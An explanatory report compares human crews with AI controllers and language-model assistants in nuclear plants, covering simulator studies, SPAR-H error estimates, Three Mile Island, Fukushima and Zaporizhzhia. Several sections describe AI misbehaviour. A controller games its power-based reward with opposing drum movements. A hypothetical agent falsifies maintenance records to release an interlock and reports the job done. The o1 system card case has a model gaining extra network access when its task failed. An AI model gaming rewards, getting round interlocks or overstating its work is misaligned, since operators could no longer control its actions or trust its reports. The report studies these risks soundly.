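The aim was to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations, which is easier than following a changing demand. The trial shows that the arrangement works, but the laboratory did not publish figures for how closely the power stayed on target.

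*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same auxiliary rod. It contains indium foil and has a motor and controller separate from the reactor's. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and commands from the AI side go only to that rod. The AI therefore could not move the reactor's three ordinary control rods.

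People could counteract the auxiliary rod even if they could not stop it from moving. While the Purdue team was calibrating it, an operator made adjustments that cancelled its effect and kept the chain reaction steady. The reactor's own safety systems could also override the controller throughout the July trial. It is unclear from the laboratory's announcement whether staff could veto individual commands before the rod moved.

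A separately funded project at Purdue adds a check before each movement. Chatzidakis (2026) outlines a design in which fixed rules first narrow down the possible actions. A neural network then forecasts how the reactor would respond to each remaining action, and a scoring system rejects any that would break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest. The University of New Mexico (2026), a partner in the project, has trained AI controllers on a simulated microreactor cooled by liquid sodium.

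### Language models as controllers and advisers

A language model can also issue the commands. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write control-rod movements as text. It has 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Over two stages of training, it learned what valid commands look like and then which commands produce which change in power.

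The researchers tested the model by running its commands in a reactor simulator, with 2,000 runs for each size of training set. They counted a run as a success if the reactor ended within 1% of the target power. The model succeeded in 6% of runs after training on 1,000 simulated cases and in 92% after training on 100,000. With the larger set, no run ended more than 10% away from the target.

About one run in twelve still falls outside the 1% band. A PID controller would detect and correct such a miss, but this model issues only one command, so it cannot. The tests also did not cover faulty sensors or abnormal conditions. Lee and colleagues present the model as a possible component within a system of checks and say that it is not a safety solution on its own.

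The trained model also moved a single bank of rods 95% of the time, although nobody had asked for this and the training cases covered four families of rod movement in balanced numbers. Lee and colleagues treat this as a success because single-bank movements were more reliable in their simulator. A real plant might have reasons to use the other movements, such as keeping the power even across the core, and a score based on total power would not reflect those reasons.

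The language-model assistant at PUR-1 only advises people and operates no equipment. Theos and colleagues built it to answer plain-language questions using the reactor's logs, technical specifications, procedures and live data. It displays each answer beside the passages it retrieved and a record of its intermediate steps. The team checked its physics models against measurements from the reactor, but those benchmarks do not cover the accuracy of the assistant's answers.

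### The missing comparison with crews

None of these projects reports a comparison with licensed operators. Tunkle and colleagues compared their controller with a PID controller, and Lee and Kim compared theirs with a simple rule and another learned controller. Lee and Kim write that their controller eased off near the target much as experienced operators do, but no operators took part in their comparison.

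The published error figures for humans and AI can't be compared directly. The Korean reviewers counted how often an operator got a step wrong, while the AI studies mostly measure how far the power was from a target. A controller that is always 0.26 points off may have made no errors by the reviewers' rules. If a controller is perfect for five hours and then turns a drum the wrong way, its average error may still be very low.

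A high correlation with a plan can be misleading, because a curve with the right shape can correlate almost perfectly even if many of its values are wrong. Lee and Kim report a correlation of 0.998 between their reactor's power and the planned timeline, but at one step the reactor was at 9.45% power when the plan called for 15%.

A fair comparison between AI and human crews looks feasible, at least for control-room tasks. An AI system could run the same 20 scenarios as the Korean crews on the same simulator, and the same reviewers could count its errors and corrections. Until someone does this, claims that AI is more or less reliable than a crew rest on indirect evidence.

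### Rewarding the wrong thing

Training pushes a learned controller towards whatever earns the most reward, which may differ from what its designers wanted. In the Michigan study, for example, Tunkle and colleagues tested a version in which a single controller chose a separate speed for each of the eight drums. It had the lowest average error of any controller in the first short test, 0.13 points, but it turned the drums through a total of 228 degrees, compared with 92 for the version that moved them together.

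The extra movement came from drums turning in opposite directions and cancelling each other out. In a real core, this would raise the power on one side and lower it on the other, and the fuel on the hotter side could overheat. The reward depended only on total power, and the simulator treated the whole core as a single point, so the opposing movements did not reduce the reward. In the long test, drums reached the ends of their travel, leaving few to control the reactor, and the average error rose to 2.2 points.

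The researchers then subtracted points whenever the drums moved at different speeds. A large penalty tended to make the controller keep every drum still, which avoided the penalty but left the reactor's power uncontrolled, while a small one had no effect. With the penalty they chose, the drums still moved unequally and the controller failed the long test. Judging from its total and average errors, the run lasted only about 26 minutes out of five and a half hours. Test runs ended early only if power exceeded 110%.

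The researchers succeeded by changing the structure to use eight copies of one controller, each handling a single drum, so drums in the same position always received the same command. This version was slightly less accurate than the PID controller in the first short test, but it kept the drums synchronized and compensated when the researchers disabled one.

The basic reward formula can also favor ending a run early. If the error stays above two points, the reward is negative, so every extra second lowers the controller's score, and it would score better by straying far enough from the target to end the run. The trained controllers were accurate enough for this not to matter, but a designer could easily miss the same flaw in a harder task.

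### When the plant differs from the simulator

A learned controller trains on a simulator and then runs a plant that behaves a little differently. For example, Theos and colleagues took the PUR-1 reactor through two cycles of startup, power changes and shutdown, and its measured power differed from their model's predictions by an average of 9.2%. They attributed most of this to imperfect calibration of the control rods and to small errors in each part of the model feeding into the next.

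Testing a model only against the simulation it was trained on can hide such errors. One of the Purdue models, which estimates the density of neutrons throughout the core, came within 3.6% of the detailed simulation it had learned from but was 17.8% off from measurements of gold foils irradiated at the edge of the core. The simulation was itself 6.8% off at the foils, so part of the error came from the simulation and part from the model's imperfect copy of it.

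An error of this size matters less for a controller that receives a new reading every second. If a drum has 9% less effect than expected, the next readings show that the power is still too high, and the controller turns the drum further. The error matters more for a safety check based on forecasts, like the one that Chatzidakis outlines. If the forecasts were 9% too low, the check could approve a movement that was forecast to take the power to 102% but would actually take it past 110%.

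Real sensors and timing can also differ from the simulation. The ultrasonic sensor that tracks the auxiliary rod at PUR-1 picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave wrong positions, until the team moved it and filtered its readings. Tunkle and colleagues assumed that readings and commands arrive exactly one second apart, but they note that the intervals would vary in a real system.

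Theos and colleagues conclude that learned models need regular checks against new data from the reactor, and sometimes retraining. But a retrained model may behave differently from the one that passed the original tests. Simulators differ most from the real plant in unfamiliar conditions, which are most likely in an accident.

### Invented facts and inconsistent answers

An operator might ask a language-model assistant which valves isolate a leaking steam generator. If the model hallucinates, it might list the valves for a different generator or cite a procedure step that does not exist, in the same tone it would use for a correct answer.

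A model may also ignore an unusual reading and report a typical value instead. Lee and colleagues describe tests in which models estimated the size and speed of objects in videos. When the testers removed the video and left only written hints, the models did almost as well, which suggests that they had hardly been using the video. When the testers changed the scale in the hints to something unrealistic, the answers often drifted back to typical values.

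The equivalent error in a control room would be an assistant reporting normal pressure during a leak because pressure is nearly always normal. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. The error would still be hard to catch in routine use because the typical answer is usually right.

Displaying sources, as the PUR-1 assistant does, lets operators quickly spot some of these errors, such as a cited step that does not exist or belongs to another procedure. It helps less when the assistant has overlooked a more relevant document or misread a live value.

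Language models can also give different answers to the same question. The PUR-1 assistant has an adjustable temperature setting, which controls how random its answers are. At a high setting, two operators could ask about the same alarms and receive different diagnoses. Even at a low setting, rewording the question can change the answer.

Learned controllers are less inconsistent. Tunkle and colleagues used random actions during training to make the controller explore, then switched the randomness off for testing, so the finished controller always responds to the same four numbers with the same drum speed. People are inconsistent, which is one reason plants have written procedures. An assistant that sent operators back to the right procedure could make a crew more consistent.

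### Working around a restriction

An agent with several tools may reach its goal in a way its operators never meant to allow. Suppose a plant tells an agent to return the reactor to full power by morning, but a failed detector has triggered an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions, so the control rods cannot move. If the agent can also edit maintenance records, it might mark the detector as bypassed, which would release the interlock. Every command would be valid, and the agent would report that it had finished the job.

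OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a language model doing something similar in a computer security test. The model had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve hidden text, but a bug in the test setup kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found a misconfigured host that gave it control over the test programs. It then started a new copy of the broken program with a command that printed the hidden text. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but noted that the model had gained extra access when its original task proved impossible.

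For comparison, the Korean reviewers found no unauthorised equipment operation in 165 simulator runs. A hypothetical agent that broke a restriction in 1% of runs would have about a one-in-five chance of matching that record by luck. At 5%, the chance would be about one in 5,000. Human crews do sometimes break restrictions to finish a job. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators withdrew more control rods than the rules allowed so they could carry out a test.

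The rates at which general-purpose agents cheat in tests would not transfer directly to a plant. Tests for cheating presumably offer more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does, so the rates would be too high for routine operation. They could also be too low, because an agent in a plant might work for months and meet conflicts between its instructions and its restrictions that testers had not anticipated. The rate would depend on the agent's access too, since an agent that can only display advice has far fewer restrictions to work around than one that can use controls, maintenance records and email.

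The unit of measurement may differ too. A test might count the runs in which an agent breaks a restriction, whereas a probabilistic risk assessment needs the probability of a particular wrong action at a particular moment, such as releasing an interlock while the rods are moving. The o1 case is even harder to convert into a probability because it is a single incident without the number of attempts. The event reports that the NRC once tried to use for operators had the same weakness.

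## How emergencies affect operators and AI

Error rates from ordinary training are a poor guide to how operators will perform in the worst hours of an accident. Korean operators misread an indicator about once in 500 attempts, but in a Norwegian experiment half the crews failed to find and isolate a leak after the researchers removed the readings that normally reveal it. AI doesn't tire or panic, but it depends on the same readings, and researchers have tested it under these conditions much less than they have tested crews.

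### Working out an error probability with SPAR-H

Risk analysts account for difficult conditions with performance shaping factors, which raise or lower a basic error probability. One widely used method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which simplifies Swain's handbook. The analyst treats a task as either diagnosis, with a basic error probability of 0.01, or action, with 0.001, and then rates eight factors. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the values from the 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883. These are the ones for diagnosis:

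| Factor | Multipliers that lower the probability | Multipliers that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Extra 0.1, expansive 0.01 to 0.1 | Barely adequate 10, inadequate: certain failure |
| Stress | None | High 2, extreme 5 |
| Complexity | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 | Moderate 2, high 5 |
| Experience and training | High 0.5 | Low 10 |
| Procedures | Based on symptoms 0.5 | Poor 5, incomplete 20, none 50 |
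| Displays and controls | Good 0.5 | Poor 10, missing or misleading 50 |
| Fitness for duty | None | Degraded 5, unfit: certain failure |
| Work processes | Good 0.8 | Poor 2 |

Suppose a crew under extreme stress has barely enough time to diagnose a highly complex fault. The multipliers are 10, 5 and 5, and their product is 250. Multiplying 0.01 by 250 gives 2.5, which cannot be a probability. When three or more factors are adverse, the manual therefore requires a correction:

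error probability = (basic probability × product) ÷ (basic probability × (product − 1) + 1)

Here the formula gives 2.5 ÷ (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or about 0.72. It multiplies the odds of an error instead of the probability. The odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 250 gives 250 to 99, or 250 errors in 349 attempts.

Oddly, the three-factor rule can leave the error estimate almost unchanged when a third adverse factor is added. If only time and stress are adverse, analysts do not apply the correction, and the estimate is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If the fault is also moderately complex, they apply the correction, and the estimate is 0.503.

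Time has one of the largest effects in the table. If an AI assistant narrowed down the causes quickly enough to give the crew nominal rather than barely adequate time, the estimate in the example would fall from 0.72 to 0.25. This assumes that the assistant is right and that the crew doesn't spend the saved time checking its answer.

### How much data the multipliers rest on

Most of the multipliers come from Swain's handbook, which itself relied heavily on judgment. The basic error probability of 0.01 is the handbook's figure for a control-room diagnosis within 30 minutes. The multiplier of 5 for high complexity comes from its estimate for a crew responding to six alarms at once. SPAR-H bases its multiplier for missing or misleading displays on the worst display or control problem in the handbook, a control that works the opposite way from what people expect. That is a weak basis for estimating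 how a false reading affects a diagnosis.

The handbook did not cover conditions that improve performance, so SPAR-H's developers used expert judgment to estimate the multipliers for them. For diagnosis under extreme stress, the handbook gives an error probability of 0.25 and SPAR-H gives 0.05. Boring and Blackman explain that there is little data to resolve this difference, because experiments that put people under extreme stress are difficult and raise ethical problems.

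Multiplying the factors also assumes that each adds a separate difficulty, but a complex fault uses up time and causes stress. The 1995 version of SPAR-H combined stress, complexity and workload in one factor, which multiplied the basic error probability by at most 5 unless time ran out. The 1999 revision split it into three factors, which together can multiply that probability by 250. Groth (2009) found that performance shaping factors depend on one another in almost every set that analysts use, and that few methods allow for this. The NRC has since paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, combines such factors.

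The 0.72 is therefore best read as a rough warning that the crew will probably fail. The method is not nearly precise enough to show that a new AI assistant has cut the risk from 0.72 to 0.60.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

The most direct evidence on crews in difficult conditions comes from the Halden project's simulator in Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes the project, which involved organisations from ten countries. Bye's *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned* (2018) reports that 14 licensed crews ran the scenarios, while 13 teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them.

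The crews faced two versions of a steam generator tube rupture. In the easy version, radiation alarms on the steam side warned them almost immediately. In the complex version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings failed, which the crews had no reason to expect. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) reports how many crews failed each task.

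| Task | Easy version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency injection | 0 of 14 | Not counted |
| Block a partly open relief valve, indicator showing "open" | Not included | 0 of 7 |
| Block a partly open relief valve, indicator showing "closed" | Not included | 7 of 7 |

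The complications made diagnosis much harder but had little effect on cooling the reactor or lowering its pressure. According to Bye, most of the crews that found the leak in the complex version got to the right procedure by working out the fault themselves, mainly from the rising water level in one steam generator, rather than by following a written step.

The last two rows show the effect of a single false reading. Crews had used a relief valve to lower the pressure, and it stayed partly open when they tried to close it. They then had five minutes to give the order to close a second valve that blocks the same pipe. Every crew whose indicator read "open" gave the order in time, and none of the crews whose indicator falsely read "closed" did. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of a split this clean would have been about 1 in 3,400.

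Ten crews also provided usable results for a loss of all feedwater. Once the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%, the procedure called for feed and bleed, the emergency cooling method that pumps water through the reactor itself. In the complex version, two of the three gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the real level fell to zero. Seven of the ten crews started feed and bleed only after the steam generators had boiled dry, all within 25 minutes of that point. In the easy version, none failed to start it before that point.

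Liao and colleagues observed that some operators coped with stress by following procedures literally, even waiting for conditions to worsen until they met the written criterion. A conventional program that followed this procedure step by step would have made the same mistake. Unlike the crews, it would never have recovered, because the readings from the stuck gauges would never have met the criterion.

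A follow-up study in the United States tested four crews in a scenario where an electrical panel failed, setting off a flood of alarms and forcing them to control several systems by hand. The alarms kept the crews busy and hid a second problem, the loss of cooling to the seals of the reactor's main pumps. All four crews failed to stop the pumps and start a backup pump in time. However, all four coped with another scenario, in which a false reading suggested that a pump was delivering water to the steam generators when none was reaching them.

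### What the analysts had predicted

The analysts mostly recognised which tasks would be hardest but underestimated how often crews would fail them. For the relief valve that falsely showed "closed" and the leak without radiation readings, many of their estimates were below the entire range that the results supported. Different teams' estimates for the same tube-rupture task also differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even without the highest and lowest estimates.

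They were too pessimistic about recovery. Many assumed, as the handbook's rule on dependence suggests, that a crew that missed the first deadline for feed and bleed would be more likely to miss the second, but none of the seven crews missed the second. Missing the first deadline may have made them more alert to the problem, and standard practice doesn't account for that effect.

Liao and colleagues stress that these scenarios were much harder than those in a normal risk assessment and that some of the deadlines were stricter. Crews often completed a task after technically failing it, so a failure rate of 50% here does not mean that half of real tube ruptures would end badly. The samples were also small. Bye quotes the final report's conclusion that the results are weak evidence about error probabilities much below 0.05 to 0.1, the range that probably includes most of the easy tasks.

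The researchers hoped to identify which performance shaping factor caused each failure, but this was harder than they expected. Bye writes that several factors usually acted together, and that enough training could have made up for a poor procedure or a faulty display. This is a problem for SPAR-H, which needs a separate number for each factor.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi

The relief valve test closely resembles the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1979 a relief valve there opened and stuck on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the crew took it to mean the valve had closed.

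At Three Mile Island in 1979, reactor water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the pressure fell. Steam formed in the rest of the system and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators' training had emphasised never letting the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water injection that had started automatically. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The misdiagnosis lasted about 138 minutes, according to *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Roughly half the core melted, which probably would not have happened if the crew had left the injection running.

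At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, people had to do the work of equipment that had failed. The tsunami flooded batteries as well as generators, and the operators of Units 1 and 2 lost their lights and almost all their instruments. They took batteries from cars and wired them to the panels to read the water level. Workers pumped seawater into the reactors with fire engines and went into dark, radioactive buildings to open vent valves by hand. They had no procedure for losing power and instruments at several reactors at once.

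These efforts did not save the three cores. False readings misled people here too. On the first evening, a gauge at Unit 1 showed water above the top of the fuel when the fuel was probably already uncovered. At the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, which still had power from one outside line, workers laid about nine kilometres of cable by hand and restored cooling to all the reactors before any fuel melted.

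Human error probabilities capture only part of how people affect an emergency. An assessment would include a crew cutting back injection by mistake, but it would give little or no credit for workers wiring car batteries to a panel, because nobody could have specified that task in advance. Replacing people with AI because of their error rates alone would therefore ignore some of the value of having them there.

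### AI with missing or false readings

AI would avoid some of the problems crews face in an emergency, because it has no equivalent of stress or fatigue and can process 100 alarms within seconds. At Three Mile Island, an assistant could have compared the "closed" light with the falling pressure and the high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, and suggested a leak. It could also have searched for similar events. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the injection, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

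Whether a learned model would detect the contradiction depends on its training. If the valve indicator is correct in every training run, "closed" always means that nothing is leaking through that valve, so the model is likely to learn to rely on it. It may then make the same mistake as the seven Halden crews, and just as consistently. Designers can reduce this risk by including runs with false indicators, but they have to anticipate which indicators might fail and how.

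Published tests cover only simple sensor faults, such as the single stuck signal in Lee and Kim's experiment. The gauge failure at Halden would be a harder test. Two of the three gauges froze and agreed on the wrong level, so a controller that took a majority vote would have chosen that level over the correct reading from the third.

A separate model could check the sensors before the controller uses them. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes one meant to identify which sensors are wrong and for how long. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. If it has learned how the readings normally relate to each other, a false reading should stand out because the reconstruction does not match it. For instance, it might flag readings that show a steam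 generator holding a steady water level while producing steam and receiving no water, which is impossible.

A real accident, like a broken sensor, changes how the readings relate to each other. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell. That combination would have looked abnormal to a model that had learned only normal operation, and the model might have marked the correct pressure reading as faulty. A sensor checker for emergencies needs to learn from accidents as well as normal operation so that it can tell a broken instrument from a damaged plant.

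A learned controller cannot act without readings. At Fukushima, the AI's computers would probably have relied on the same batteries that the tsunami flooded, and a link to a distant data centre might also have failed. A language model running on a laptop could still have offered ideas, and might well have suggested powering an instrument with a car battery. But people would have had to describe the situation to it, judge its answer and carry the batteries.

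### Faults that were not in the training data

A typical diagnosis model is a classifier, which assigns each set of readings to one of the faults it was trained on. If it was trained on ten faults and an eleventh occurs, it will still output ten probabilities that add up to 100%, and it may assign 95% to one of the original ten faults.

*Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) compares ways to detect faults that a model did not see in training. One of them, a deep ensemble, trains several networks on the same data from different random starting settings. The networks tend to agree on familiar faults, so disagreement suggests that a fault is new. They can also all make the same mistake, because their training data has the same gaps. A reactor can fail in far more ways than the rotating machinery in this study.

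Some nuclear results are encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes a diagnosis system that recognised unknown faults during changes in power and remained accurate when the data were noisy. It also describes two neural networks that use a virtual plant to help identify unknown anomalies and their causes. In tests like these, an "unknown" fault is usually one researchers know about but left out of the training data. It will tend to resemble the faults in that data more than a fault nobody anticipated would. Random noise is also easier to handle than a gauge stuck at a believable value, because noise averages out over time.

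Even so, a model that reliably indicated when it did not recognise an event would be very useful. The crew could stop looking for a matching procedure and concentrate on keeping the fuel covered, which the symptom-based emergency procedures allow them to do without a diagnosis. A confident wrong answer would be worse than none, because it could commit the crew to the wrong procedure, much as the pressuriser level did at Three Mile Island.

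### Can simulators supply the missing accidents?

AI can practise on more simulated accidents than people can. Bye counts more than 250 simulator runs by crews at Halden and in related studies between 2006 and 2018. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model developed and tested with 11,000 simulated accidents.

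The model forecasts how an accident will develop over 72 hours. A controller or an adviser could use its forecasts to compare possible actions, but the model itself does not control anything. All 11,000 cases start with a Korean reactor losing the water that cools its pumps and other equipment. They differ in when equipment fails and when operators take emergency measures. The model predicts ten readings, such as core temperature and water level, and uses each prediction as the input for the next.

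Jeong and colleagues kept 1,100 of the cases for testing. They scored each forecast with *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average value for that case. The median score was about 0.95, but 3.8% of the forecasts scored below zero. Errors accumulated as the model built on its own predictions, and the typical error grew from 0.16% of a reading's range at the first step to 8.3% at the last.

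These failures occurred on accidents of the same type, at the same plant, in the same simulator as the training cases. The model also received the true times at which pumps started or stopped and operators acted, which nobody would know in a real emergency. When the researchers froze this information at its starting values in a test on an earlier version of the model, the median score fell to −4.68.

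To catch bad forecasts, the researchers measured how far each one strayed from the conditions in the training data, and sent those that strayed too far back to the original, slower simulator. In a test on 550 cases, this check accepted 202 forecasts, none of which scored below zero. It rejected the other 348, of which only 18 had a negative score. The check was cautious enough to avoid the worst failures, but it lost most of the gain in speed that an operator would want from such a model during an accident.

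On average across four versions of the model, 8.8% of the accepted forecasts still failed at least one check on the temperature at the core's exit. Jeong and colleagues describe the distance measure as a diagnostic within the range of the training data, not as a safety gate or a proven detector of unfamiliar accidents.

Running more simulations would help with accidents that engineers can already describe, but it cannot correct errors in the simulator's physics. Such errors also affected human training before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident found that the simulator used to train the plant's operators could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell. Training an AI controller on that simulator would not have exposed it to this pattern either, however many runs it completed.

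Simulators are better today, partly because of that accident, and AI could be trained on several of them with the physics varied at random. This would probably make it less sensitive to errors in any one simulator, but the training would still leave out events that nobody thought to include. Crews have the same gap in their training, but the workers at Fukushima could also use practical knowledge from outside the simulator, while a learned controller has only its training runs. A language model is trained on a much wider range of material, but there is little evidence yet on how well it would apply that knowledge in an accident.

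### Language models that play the crew

Real crews are expensive to study, so some researchers are trying to simulate them. In Xiao and colleagues' TEAM-SimHRA, three language-model agents play members of the Three Mile Island crew, each with a role and a rank. Every ten simulated minutes, the agents receive an update on events at the plant and discuss it in turn. Another agent then scores the conversation on measures such as how long the crew took to find the right diagnosis and how often members suppressed their concerns.

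A run passed if its scores were close enough to the historical record. For example, the diagnosis had to take between 100 and 170 minutes, and the agents had to suppress at least 90% of their concerns. Of the 30 runs, 23 produced usable scores, and 10 of those passed. In a similar simulation of Chernobyl, 10 of 19 usable runs passed.

Xiao and colleagues report an average delay of 134.8 minutes, close to the historical 138. However, their method includes only runs that passed in this comparison, and a run could pass only if its delay was between 100 and 170 minutes, so the average was bound to fall in that range.

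The simulation also included a hidden moderator agent that sent private corrections to any crew member who departed from the historical record. In the Three Mile Island simulation, it intervened most often when the agents were moving towards a better diagnosis than the real crew's. Xiao and colleagues write that the agents would have changed their minds sooner without it. The moderator therefore kept the agents to the historical mistakes that the simulation was meant to reproduce.

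The simulation does not show that language models diagnose accidents better than people, either. Three Mile Island is among the most discussed accidents in history, and the model had almost certainly read about the stuck valve during training. The agents also played crew members under their real names, which made the accident easy to recognise.

Instructors could use simulations like this to think of ways a team might go wrong, then try them out on real crews. The simulations don't provide error rates for a risk assessment. A fairer test would follow the Halden design. The agents would run a new scenario without a moderator, and the researchers would publish the results before any real crew attempted the scenario. If the agents failed on the same tasks as the crews and about as often, analysts would have some reason to trust the agents on scenarios that no crew has run.

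## How war, sabotage and cyberattack affect operators and AI

Simulator studies measure how operators cope with equipment that breaks by chance, but in a war or a cyberattack, someone is trying to make the operators fail. Threats and exhaustion can wear down a crew. They would not affect AI, but an attacker might take over the AI or feed it false readings. The best evidence on crews comes from the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022. The best evidence on machines comes from Stuxnet, a program that wrecked equipment at an Iranian enrichment plant while the operators' screens looked normal. Stuxnet attacked conventional automation, and there appears to be no public record of an attack on AI that was controlling a nuclear plant.

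### Why past failure rates mislead

Risk assessments mostly treat failures as random. Suppose a controller follows the majority of three water-level gauges, and each gauge gives a false reading one time in 1,000, independently of the others. At least two will be wrong at the same time about three times in a million. That probability doesn't apply to an attacker who can alter the signals from all three gauges and choose the moment when a false level would do the most harm.

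Test results for AI have the same limitation. A learned controller might give a dangerous command for one combination of readings in a million. That combination would rarely come up by chance, but an attacker with a copy of the controller could search for it in advance. An attacker can't copy a human crew and rehearse against it, but can read the crew's procedures and threaten its members.

Security planners define what an attacker might be able to do, such as arriving with a certain number of armed people or getting help from an employee, and check whether the plant could withstand it. They do this instead of relying on how often attacks have happened in the past. An AI controller would need this kind of review as well as a measured error rate.

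### The occupation of Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, has six reactors and stands on the front line. Russian forces took control of it on 4 March 2022. Much of what outsiders know about conditions there comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which has kept experts at the site since September 2022.

Within days of the takeover, Ukraine reported that the regular staff were still running the plant but that managers needed the Russian commander's approval for any action, including technical operation of the reactors (IAEA, *Update 13*, 2022). The soldiers had also switched off some mobile networks and the internet, and Ukraine's nuclear regulator could no longer reach the plant by landline, e-mail or fax. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, told the IAEA that it had a few experts at the plant but had not taken operational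 control.

The first IAEA team to visit heard a milder account from plant managers, who said that senior operations managers made the operating decisions, based on the technical specifications. Managers at an occupied plant may not have felt free to say anything else. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) describes military trucks in two turbine halls and an emergency centre that plant staff could not use because the military had occupied it. Operators needed the soldiers' permission to reach the cooling ponds. The plant had 907 emergency-response staff instead of 1,230, and 80 firefighters instead of 150.

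The IAEA called the constant stress on the operators unsustainable and warned that it could lead to more human error. It did not publish a count of errors, so nobody can say how much the occupation has raised the error rate.

Many of the staff have since left. AFP's *Ukrainian nuclear staff barred from Russia held plant* reports that the workforce fell from 11,500 before the war to 4,500 under the Russian operator in early 2024. A source at Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, told AFP that Russia was making employees take Russian citizenship and sign new contracts. Davenport's *Russia Bars Ukrainian Operators From Zaporizhzhia* (2024) reports that Russia then announced that Energoatom's remaining employees could no longer work at the site.

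The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated that about 100 people had refused the contracts, while Ukraine's energy minister said 380 and warned that the plant was heading for an accident. Grossi, however, answered "not directly" when asked whether barring them from the plant raised security concerns, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *IAEA chief does not consider Ukrainian personnel's lack of access* (2024).

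Energoatom says that only 22 of the plant's 159 pre-war licensed specialists remain. Grossi replied in April 2026 that the plant had enough staff for cold shutdown, when a reactor is off and its cooling water is well below boiling point. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) reports at least three authorised people in each of the six control rooms. That is at least 18 people at any one time, and 22 specialists could not fill those posts around the clock, so Energoatom is probably leaving out operators whom Russia has authorised. In 2024 the plant was also extending its operators' authorisations to cover all six reactors and giving them extra simulator training, according to the IAEA's *Update 211* (2024).

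The most serious allegations are of violence against staff. The Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) reports Energoatom's statement that at least one employee died from a beating in a police station after refusing to cooperate. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, says that Russia has illegally detained and abused at least 78 power plant employees. These accounts come from the Ukrainian side, and the IAEA's experts would have difficulty checking them because security personnel have sometimes prevented them from talking openly with staff.

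### Twenty-eight losses of outside power

All six reactors have been off for at least four years, but the plant still needs electricity to cool the fuel in the reactors and storage pools. In December 2025 it lost all outside power for the 12th time in nearly four years of war, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. It had 16 more losses in less than a year, with the 28th on 25 November 2026. The typical estimate in American risk studies is one such loss per plant in about 30 years.

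Some losses of outside power have been brief. The IAEA's *Update 348* (2026) describes one that lasted about an hour. Another, in August and September 2026, lasted 18 days and ran down the diesel reserves. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) quotes Grossi's warning that the plant faced a possible station blackout, the loss of both outside power and the emergency generators, as at Fukushima.

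When the last power line failed at the start of the November emergency, the four diesel generators on standby, out of 19, started automatically. The plant then shut two of them down to save fuel, turned off the site's heating, and stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the cooling water was slowly warming, so the pumps would have to restart from time to time.

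These measures left enough fuel for more than ten days, and the outage lasted nearly eleven. According to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), the plant reported on 1 December that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March. Technicians could repair the line only after the IAEA arranged a ceasefire, the ninth of its kind. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that the plant reconnected on the evening of 5 December. It still depends on a single line because the main line has been out of service since March.

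AI could have helped plan diesel use, though a spreadsheet could probably have done so too. It was harder to persuade two armies to stop firing, get diesel across a war zone and repair the power line. The crew also had more time to correct mistakes, because nuclear fuel that has been cooling for four years gives off little heat. A mistake with the pumps would probably take days to become dangerous. At a plant running at full power, the same crew under the same pressure would have far less time.

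### Decisions free of undue pressure

Two days before Russia took the Zaporizhzhia plant, IAEA head Rafael Grossi set out seven conditions for nuclear safety in wartime, known as the seven pillars. They cover intact buildings, working safety equipment, operating staff, outside power, supply chains, radiation monitoring and emergency plans, and communication with the regulator. All seven are based on existing IAEA standards. In its September 2025 report, the agency judged that six were fully or partly compromised at the plant.

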